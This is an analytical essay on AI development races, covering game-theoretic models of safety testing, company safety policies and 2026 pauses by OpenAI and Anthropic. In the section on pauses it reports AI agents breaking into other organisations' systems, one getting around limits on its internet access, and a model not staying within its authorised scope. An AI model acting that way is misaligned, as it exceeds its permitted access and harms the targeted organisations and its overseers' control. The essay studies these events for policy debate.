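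When *b* is 0.7, each developer wants to do whatever the other does, so the situation is stable whether both test or both skip. If both test, a developer who switched to skipping would see its payoff fall from 0.81 to 0.77. If both skip, a developer who switched to testing would see its payoff fall from 0.68 to 0.64. This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Both prefer the stag, but a hunter who doubts that his partner will help goes after the hare.

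Above 0.875, a developer should test even if its rival doesn't, because it cares so little about who wins that the extra safety is worth more to it than the lost chance of winning.

In the stag hunt, whether a developer should test depends on how much it trusts its rival to test too. With *b* at 0.7, testing is the better choice if the developer is at least 55% sure that its rival will test. The threshold rises to 92% with *b* at 0.6 and falls to 22% with *b* at 0.8. Askell and colleagues make the same point more generally, listing five things that make cooperation more likely: trust, a large gain from cooperating together, a small loss from cooperating alone, a small gain from betraying a partner, and a large loss if both sides defect.

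The example also shows why carelessness spreads. If a developer's rival tests, the developer would raise the chance of a catastrophe from 5% to 17% by skipping its own tests. But if the rival already skips, testing lowers the chance only from 20% to 17%, and still reduces the developer's chance of winning by 30 percentage points. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the shared catastrophe does not affect either racer's decision, because it would hit both of them whoever moved first.

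If a careless winner ruined only itself, and the loser still got *b*, testing would always be better once *b* was above 0.7, instead of 0.875. The threshold is higher when the harm is shared because losing to a careless rival then gives no protection.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

The distinction matters for policy because a promise to be careful needs an enforcer in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by breaking it. In a stag hunt, each side wants to keep its promise as long as it expects the other to do the same.

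People who think a pause is impossible usually describe something like a prisoner's dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms control agreement would be extremely unstable in a tight race, because it would be too easy for one side to break out and reach superintelligence first. A philosophy teacher quotes him in order to disagree, in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*. In this post's model, two sides choose between building superintelligence and not building it, and nothing happens if both refrain. If only one side builds, it gets a benefit *W* from winning unless it loses control of its AI, in which case both sides suffer a loss *D*. Breaking a mutual pause is then a bad bet whenever

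chance of losing control > *W* / (*W* + *D*)

The threshold is 50% if the catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if it is nine times as bad. The heads of several AI companies have estimated the risk at about 10% or higher.

This formula leaves out the harm from losing the race, since nobody loses while both sides pause, so the post dismisses the worry that coming second would be ruinous. But that harm matters when one side doubts that the other will pause. Suppose the catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good and has a 20% chance of happening. Under the post's payoffs, if losing is as bad as winning is good, a side should pause when it is at least 44% sure that the other side will. If losing is five times as bad, it has to be at least 71% sure. The greater harm from losing makes a mutual pause harder to reach, though the pause is still stable.

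The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result in a model where the race unfolds over time. Two firms choose their speed at every moment while safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate. Both are in danger whenever the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that knowledge. When the danger is low, only racing is stable. When it is intermediate, the firms may end up either racing or pacing themselves, and when it is high, only pacing is stable. Racing can remain stable even when safety knowledge grows very fast.

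States may face the same choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, each of which can either pause or race and accept a 15% risk of catastrophe. Racing is the only stable outcome when both states value winning highly, fear catastrophe too little and are about equally advanced. A mutual pause is easier to sustain when the prize for winning is smaller or when it is uncertain whether superintelligence is possible. The paper had not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

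All of these results depend on the risk that developers believe they face. A company that privately thinks the danger is 1% will act as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma, even if the true danger is 20%. One such company can start a race, because a more worried rival will expect it to skip its tests and may do the same. Believing the risk is large may not prevent a race either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival. In the two-developer example, when *b* is 0, a developer with a careful rival would also accept such a risk, skipping its tests as long as an untested AI had less than about a 41% chance of causing a catastrophe.

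In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said, and Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better. These preferences fit a stag hunt, a game in which each player prefers to cooperate if the others will, although both men could state them without committing to anything. Amodei added that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins from this exchange and models what happens when a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes self-enforcing, and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. The same is true if each firm thinks the other is too likely never to stop.

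### Racing to the Precipice

In reality, developers can choose many levels of care between full testing and none. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model that allows for this, and much of the later work starts from it. It works as follows:

- Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
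- The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first and wins.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

The letter *e* stands for enmity, and 1 − *e* plays the same role as *b* in the two-developer example. A high *μ* means skill matters more than cutting corners.

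Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by about *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. It also adds *ε* to the chance of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

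*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

More teams or more enmity therefore lower the level of safety, and a higher *μ* raises it. When the formula gives a number above 1, teams take every precaution.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team wins, but it has to take just enough risk that the runner-up would gain nothing by taking more to overtake it. Its safety level is its lead divided by *e*. When *e* is 1, a team that leads by 0.5 runs a 50% risk of disaster, and a team that leads by 0.1 runs a 90% risk.

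In an intermediate case, each team knows only its own capability. The table gives the chance of disaster when *μ* is 2, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

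More knowledge raises the danger because it lets a team see when carelessness would help it win. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so a careless winner is likely only when all the teams are weak. When every team's capability is public, one close rival is enough to make the winner careless, and that is more common than all the teams being weak. A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rivals' can't tell whether it is weak or has a close rival, so it chooses a moderate level of care.

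There are exceptions. When enmity is low and skill matters little, making every team's capability public can be safer than letting each team know only its own. When skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team can choose any disaster risk from 0% to 100%, and that each unit of safety it gives up adds one unit of capability. Nobody has measured either relationship for AI, so the resulting percentages are not forecasts.

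In Armstrong's model, knowing a rival's position can encourage risk. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes it harder for firms to keep a slow pace. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose once and can't respond to each other. If firms can change course, each can speed up when it sees its rival do so, and this threat helps keep both slow. If a rival would take long enough to notice, a firm gains by cheating. Seeing what a rival is doing can therefore support restraint, but benchmark scores mostly reveal positions and don't show whether a company has cut its testing short.

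Good monitoring doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped may wait for that confirmation before stopping itself. If both firms wait, neither stops. Faster detection can therefore make the outcome worse before further gains in speed improve it.

### What happens when more firms join

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn of the University of Chicago and Vanderbilt University, models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous when it does.

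A simple example, not taken from their paper, suggests why. Suppose that each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed, and that losing is worth nothing. If one of two equal firms becomes 1% faster, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 50.25%, a proportional gain of half a percent. If one of ten equal firms does so, its chance rises from 10% to about 10.09%, a proportional gain of nine-tenths of a percent. A firm's own safety spending matters to it only if it wins, so it weighs safety against this proportional gain, which is nearly twice as large with ten firms as with two.

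Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm expects to benefit from building AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level, but that firms keep racing above that level even though the expected value of building AGI is negative. Asked why, Wioletta Dziuda answered, "Because other firms are racing," according to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026). A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race.

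Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safe win is worth 1 to a firm, a catastrophe is worth −3, and whichever AGI arrives first has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. Building AGI then has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.9, or −0.2, so the firm would prefer that nobody built it. But if a rival is going ahead anyway, staying out is worth −0.9, while joining with an even chance of winning is worth −0.55. The firm therefore joins even though it judges the danger correctly.

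Competitive pressure could explain why the head of an AI company might warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while investing billions of dollars. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita says that firms may support industry-wide rules because these would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. But a firm might also behave this way because it is exaggerating the danger to attract attention, or because it hopes regulation will burden its smaller rivals, so the behaviour alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

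Restricting resources such as computing power does not always make AGI safer. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, since each firm has more to spend on both aims. Dziuda therefore favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. That would leave powerful AI in fewer hands, a serious drawback for anyone worried about people using AI to seize power.

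In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, another economist, Gan (2026), tries to work out which premise matters most. He models three companies during the period between the Automated Coder and TED-AI. If they race, they get through it in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they follow a common rule on how much of their computing power goes to research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. The outcomes differ because the companies compete for a prize and because each bears only part of the danger it creates. Removing the competition for the prize first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk. Averaging over both orders of removal attributes 65% of the gap to this competition, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

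Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, and set the companies' sensitivity to the contest so that they would race at the speed he had assumed. His results are therefore not evidence that AI companies behave this way. The results do show that if companies are racing this fast, concern for their own survival and ordinary impatience can't explain it, and the wish to beat each other must play a large part.

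He also finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all of them, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. In the more encouraging Chicago model, a firm that can convincingly commit to caution leads its competitors to slow down too. These findings are compatible, since a rival may respond to restraint without matching it.

### Objections to the premises

Being first may be worth less than the argument assumes. Askell and colleagues point out that companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and face clearer regulation, and that some business research finds these advantages often outweigh those of moving first. The race may also have no end, with companies competing to stay ahead as they do in most industries. They would then still feel some pressure to hurry, but a company that fell behind might still catch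 up.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can make firms release AI too early or too late. Firms release it too early when the first mover gains a large advantage, but they may also wait so that they can learn from their rivals' experiments without taking the risk themselves. Both effects are plausible, and they probably apply to different decisions. A bank deciding when to give AI control of its payments can gain by watching others, but a laboratory loses more by waiting if it expects its next model to help build the one after it.

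A developer with a secure lead has room to be careful. This follows from the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a team takes no risk if its lead is larger than *e*. It also has some experimental support. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on a game in which pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. People chose the unsafe option less often when they were ahead and more often when they were behind or when their opponent had just chosen it. These findings come from exploratory analyses, and the risk in the game fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people act when others would share the harm.

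But a lead makes only the leader more careful. Roussel and colleagues call it "subversion" when the leading state pauses and the one behind keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. The leader then needs a large enough lead to test and still win, and it may have only a poor estimate of how capable its rivals' unreleased models are.

Safety can also attract customers. People avoid products they believe to be dangerous, and releasing one damages a company's reputation. In the two-developer example with *b* at 0.3, if customers' trust makes a safe win worth at least 17% more to a developer that tested, each developer will test if its rival does, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt.

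Commercial pressure works best against faults that customers can see. A business will quickly notice if an AI model deletes its files, but it can't tell whether the model has a 1% or a 10% chance of escaping its developer's control. Askell and colleagues note that customers can't judge the safety of complex AI systems themselves, and that waiting to see what goes wrong is a poor method when the failure could be irreversible. Commercial pressure may therefore make AI much more reliable in everyday use without doing much to prevent the rare accidents that matter most to the argument.

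Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain by being early, don't all skimp on safety. One reason is that regulators, courts and customers have made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. The same could happen with AI, for example if liability law made developers pay for the harm they cause. The race argument therefore applies to an industry whose safety rules are still weak, and competition doesn't have to make developers careless.

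Liability comes too late for catastrophes, though. In the example with *b* at 0.3, the penalty for causing a catastrophe would have to be more than one and a half times the value of the prize to make testing the better choice whatever the rival does. A company that had just caused a catastrophe could hardly pay that much, and there might be no court left to enforce the penalty. A fine for skipping the tests could be far smaller, about 14% of the prize, because the developer would pay it every time it skipped them, not only after a catastrophe. But this solution depends on verifying that the tests took place.

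Opinions on verification differ widely. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, argues that traditional arms control suits AGI badly and proposes new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian uses. Aschenbrenner thinks that any treaty would fail. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* replies that in a stag hunt a treaty strictly speaking needs no enforcement, only assurance that the other side is complying. In that case, inspectors would not have to deter a determined cheat, but they would still have to find evidence good enough to reassure a nervous rival.

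Of the four premises, shared harm is the hardest to dispute if the accident is a loss of control over a very powerful AI. The value of being first is the most doubtful premise, and much of the argument depends on it. If a company could come second and still do well, *b* would be high and most of the pressure would disappear.

### How short timelines change the argument

The prize for developing transformative AI first grows if AI then rapidly accelerates its own development, because rivals six months behind might never catch up. Short timelines do not by themselves make the prize larger. If transformative AI arrived in 2028 and progress then continued at an ordinary pace, a company six months behind could catch up. Most people who expect transformative AI very soon also expect it to accelerate its own development, so the two claims are easy to confuse. In Gan's model, companies raced even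 faster when he shortened the transition to less than about 13 months and left their other incentives unchanged.

Faster progress also means that a company forgoes more of it when it delays for testing. If Anthropic's AI is now improving 1.9 times as fast as before, two months of testing forgoes nearly four months of progress at the old rate. The delay could be shorter if AI speeds up testing too. Slowing down may also delay a company less than it seems. In Gan's model, a company that halves the share of its computing power used for research takes only 22 months instead of 18 to make the same progress, because its total computing power keeps growing.

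Expecting transformative AI soon can make developers either less or more concerned about shared harm. Laws and courts take years to adapt, so developers who expect a decisive breakthrough within two years have little reason to fear new liability rules. But people who think that dangerous AI is close may also take the danger more seriously, and a higher perceived risk can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In the two-developer example, raising the risk from an untested AI from 20% to 40% makes "both test" stable for almost any *b*, instead of only for *b* above 0.58. An alarming demonstration of AI's abilities could therefore push developers toward an agreement, but it could also persuade them that a decisive breakthrough is close.

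Short timelines also leave fewer chances to build trust. Suppose the two developers repeat the game, with *b* still at 0.3, for each new generation of models, and accidents are small enough that both survive. Each can threaten to skip its tests in every later round if the other ever skips. This threat is enough to keep both testing if every round has at least a 45% chance of being followed by another. If they expect the next model to decide the race, the threat won't deter either of them. Askell and colleagues warned in 2019 that very rapid progress could turn a repeated game into one that developers play only once.

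Verification suffers for a similar reason, because governments and companies need time to agree on what to measure, build the tools and train the inspectors. Meanwhile, companies can keep their best models secret, and the faster AI improves, the more progress they can hide in a given period.

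## How competition has affected AI companies and governments

In 2026, AI companies weakened some of their safety rules, but they also stopped some of their most important work, and several of their leaders asked for a slowdown that would apply to everyone. This only partly fits the idea that competition makes developers careless. If that idea is right, companies will probably weaken their safety rules when rivals are close and rarely stop work that a rival would continue, and governments will probably refuse to slow their own companies for fear of other countries.

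### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to introduce stricter safeguards if a model became able to do something dangerous, such as help to make biological weapons. The company described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Semafor reports that an executive told *TIME* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

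Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial took so long that stronger models were available before it ended. Second, governments had moved slowly and had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, one company alone might be unable to build some of the safeguards planned for later models. The research organisation RAND judges that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

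Ambiguous tests would be a problem even for a company without rivals, but Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the change in the company's rules to a collective action problem. Anthropic, itself one of the competing developers, argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen, so it changed its rules because of pressure it expected from less careful rivals.

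The policy still has commitments that depend on what competitors do:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will match or exceed their safety measures, and delay until it can.
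- If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

This is roughly how a player in a stag hunt behaves, cooperating when confident that the others will too. The commitments to delay don't cover a close race against at least one careless rival, the most dangerous case according to the race argument. When Anthropic is unsure what its rivals are doing, it promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

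How much Anthropic gave up is disputed, because the old promise had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces that exception through the policy's earlier versions. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it do so whenever another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund therefore already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They think the third version changed the starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if rivals had weaker ones, but now it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

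They disliked the change at first, but came to think that honesty about constraints was better than a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. Another problem with the old policy was that it gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

The timing of the rewrite makes this incentive hard to dismiss. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced in the policy's change log that its Opus 4.6 model could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but that this was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence. Had the model crossed that threshold, the company would have had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. The new policy, which came two weeks later, had no such threshold. This shows that a company that writes its own rules can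 remove one shortly before it applies, although Anthropic wasn't simply avoiding the work. It had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, partly because it didn't trust its own judgement about the threshold.

### The threshold that Anthropic met in November

Version 3.0 kept one threshold for AI research, which Anthropic has since redefined twice. The company counts it as met if AI could replace all its research staff at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. Acceleration counts as dramatic if progress is twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause, though not necessarily the only one.

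"Twice as fast" means two years of progress in one. If the computing power developers use and the efficiency of their algorithms each normally triple every year, effective compute grows ninefold a year. At twice that rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Since July 2026, Anthropic has also excluded the case in which AI helps a great deal but something else slows progress, so the total rate stays the same.

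In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, in a filing to American securities regulators quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. The day before, it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself.

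This is the first real test of the new policy. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to put the matching safeguards in place or stop, unless it used its exception. Now it has to pursue a list of goals, such as keeping and analysing records of all its critical AI development, and publish a risk report for outside experts to review. It has to delay only if it has a clear lead or if its competitors have contained the risk. With OpenAI so close, Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence of a lead, and nobody has shown that every competitor has contained the risk. The new policy therefore makes it much easier for Anthropic to continue.

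It may also have made the company more willing to admit where it stood, as Williams and Freund's point about incentives would suggest. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it legal reasons to disclose anything investors might consider important.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework, which has two levels of danger. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company announced that it might adjust these requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to do four things first:

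1. confirm rigorously that the risks had really changed;
2. acknowledge publicly that it was making an adjustment;
3. assess that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
4. keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. The third condition is weaker than it looks, because once a rival has released a model that helps people make weapons, a second such model adds less to the overall danger. The condition is therefore easiest to meet when the rival has been most careless. If every developer followed the same rule, one bad release could lower the standard for all of them, although the fourth condition should keep the others safer than the worst developer.

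The clause is evidence that OpenAI expects competitive pressure, but not that the company has given in to it. Outsiders should be able to tell if OpenAI uses the clause, because it promised to announce any adjustment. OpenAI's best-known safety decisions of 2026 made its practice stricter.

Competition has also helped to spread safety rules. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. California, New York and the European Union then based laws on the same idea. Anthropic had hoped for this and called it a "race to the top". Imitation could now weaken the rules, because these companies can also adopt Anthropic's reasons for dropping its promises.

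### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some work in 2026 after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. The table shows what each company stopped and what had happened beforehand.

| Date | What the company stopped | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI: work on Astra that did not meet tighter controls | It could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability |
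| Announced 18 August | OpenAI: two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | The Hugging Face break-in in July |
| Announced 31 August | Anthropic: outside tests of hacking ability, and riskier training environments for several weeks | Its models had breached three organisations during tests |
| Late September | OpenAI: training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models | An agent had got around limits on its internet access |
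| Reported 28 September | OpenAI: the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests |

OpenAI described its August delays in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). The Press Trust of India attributed OpenAI's late September pause to an incident on 20 September in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), but the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Reuters reported the shelved release in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

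These decisions rule out the strongest version of the race argument, that competition prevents any company from stopping while its rivals continue. They are weaker evidence against the more modest claim that competition makes companies less careful, because a company that skips precautions until something goes wrong, and then stops to repair the damage, would have a similar record.

A pause is better evidence of restraint if the company stops before any harm occurs, gives up something valuable, and waits for a safety result rather than a date. By this standard, OpenAI's two-week pause in August is poor evidence. It followed a break-in, and OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. While Astra was restricted, OpenAI used most of the freed chips for its other models. Anthropic's pause is similarly poor evidence, because the company released a new model the day after announcing the pause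 and another model three weeks later.

OpenAI had decided in advance that a Critical model needs safeguards during development. On 7 August, it applied this rule by restricting a model that it only suspected of reaching that level. But it did so less than three weeks after discovering that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, so it is hard to know whether it would have been as strict without that incident.

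The best example of restraint is OpenAI's decision to give up its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results. Its rivals were launching new models at the time, Anthropic on 22 September and Google on 30 September. Self-interest may explain much of the decision, since businesses don't want an AI that goes beyond its instructions, and another break-in would have done serious harm to a company already under investigation.

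The late September pause was the broadest. OpenAI set no end date and promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. By 22 November, it had published results for GPT-6.2 and a still stronger internal model, so shelving one model didn't stop it from having better ones soon afterwards. The results don't show that OpenAI resumed early, because either model may have finished its initial training before the pause.

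Some people inside the companies thought this was far too little. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. The same week, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

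### Proposals to slow down together

If each company would slow down only alongside the others, a common rule should be easier to accept than a unilateral pause. Employees called for pacing in a July 2026 letter, and on 12 September Dario Amodei took up the idea in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", according to ETV Bharat. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did.

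Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this commitment and give the evaluators access similar to an employee's. The Indian Express lists Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI as further supporters of a slowdown, and Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, as opponents. Mark Zuckerberg also suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had on its own delayed a model over safety concerns.

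The supporters gave up little by agreeing, because the essay called for a joint slowdown and none existed yet. Anthropic itself continued developing models and finished training another unreleased one in September or October. METR's estimate of the company's pace covers a whole year, so it can't show whether Anthropic slowed down after mid-September, but METR thought the pace could rise further. Asking for a slowdown without slowing down looks hypocritical, though competitive pressure could also explain it.

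Lobbying is a better test of whether a company sincerely wants rules for everyone, since such a company should support those rules when a legislature proposes them. Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member, accuses technology companies of asking for one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Axios reports that he cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states.

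### A speed limit based on prediction

Any agreement on pace needs a measure of pace. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed one and released OpenAI's own figures for it. A language model begins its training by learning to predict the next token, a short piece of text, in an enormous collection of documents. This stage is called pretraining. To see how well it has worked, researchers give the model text that it has never seen and record the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next. For *N* tokens,

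log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (the sum of log *p* over all the tokens)

Lower scores are better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score 0. OpenAI tests its models on part of its own code. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, its scores convert into the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gave to the correct token.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What models could do at this level |
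|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Reason productively in steps |
| 0.76 | 47% | Produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68–0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on log-perplexity and other measurements, and on what they must achieve before crossing it. One such requirement is a successor to today's main method of monitoring AI, reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

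There may be little time to agree. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's pretraining-loss score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.76 to the 0.68–0.70 range would have taken around three years at the old rate, but takes five or six months at the new one. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term investment in research and computing power, and a smaller part to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

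The measure has a serious gap because it covers only pretraining. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop at GPT-4's score, they could still have made most of that progress.

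Comparing companies is also difficult. If a model's losses on a passage add up to 300, its score is 0.75 when its software splits the passage into 400 tokens and 1.00 when it uses 300 longer tokens, even though the model predicted the text equally well. Dividing by the number of characters would solve this, but companies also train on different mixtures of data, and OpenAI is unlikely to give its private code to its rivals. A fair comparison would probably need a neutral body with its own secret test. Even then, nobody knows the lowest achievable score. The score will improve by smaller amounts as models approach that limit, so a small improvement near the end could mean a large gain in ability.

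Cotra nevertheless calls perplexity a natural measure for pacing. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus thinks it is much better than a limit on computing power, because more efficient algorithms let a company advance without extra chips. Zvi suggests starting with each company's trend over time, which doesn't require comparable scores.

OpenAI published internal pretraining metrics even though they help competitors judge its position. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, no other company's figures were available. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains redactions because Anthropic feared helping other developers, but Anthropic could publish the same kind of scores as OpenAI without revealing its methods.

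Companies had carried out only part of the pacing agenda by the end of November.

| Measure | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pauses by single companies | OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused some work |
| Evaluators inside companies | Both have promised them; METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic were a separate project |
| Pretraining figures | OpenAI has published its own |
| A shared measure of pace | OpenAI has proposed one |
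| A shared limit | OpenAI has proposed the idea, without an agreed number |

### Can the United States slow down?

The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down without help from regulators. In September 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, explained why his government would not provide that help: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI. Goldstein, in *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, expects political deadlock in Washington to last for years and concludes that the companies will have to coordinate among themselves.

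Bessent's argument holds only if China is determined to continue regardless of what the United States does, a pause would be long enough for China to overtake the United States, and coming second would be disastrous.

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the fullest case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, and feared what an authoritarian government would do with it. He thought China could catch up by building power stations and data centres faster, and by stealing research secrets from poorly guarded American companies. He favoured speed partly for safety reasons, because he thought a lead of a year or two would give the United States time to be careful at the most dangerous stage.

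A lead makes AI safer only if the leader is willing to give up some of it to be careful. Bessent's rule prevents this because it never allows a pause. Someone who accepts Aschenbrenner's argument should want the government to decide in advance how large a lead is enough and what it would do with the extra time. Better security would help under either view, since it protects the lead without speeding up development.

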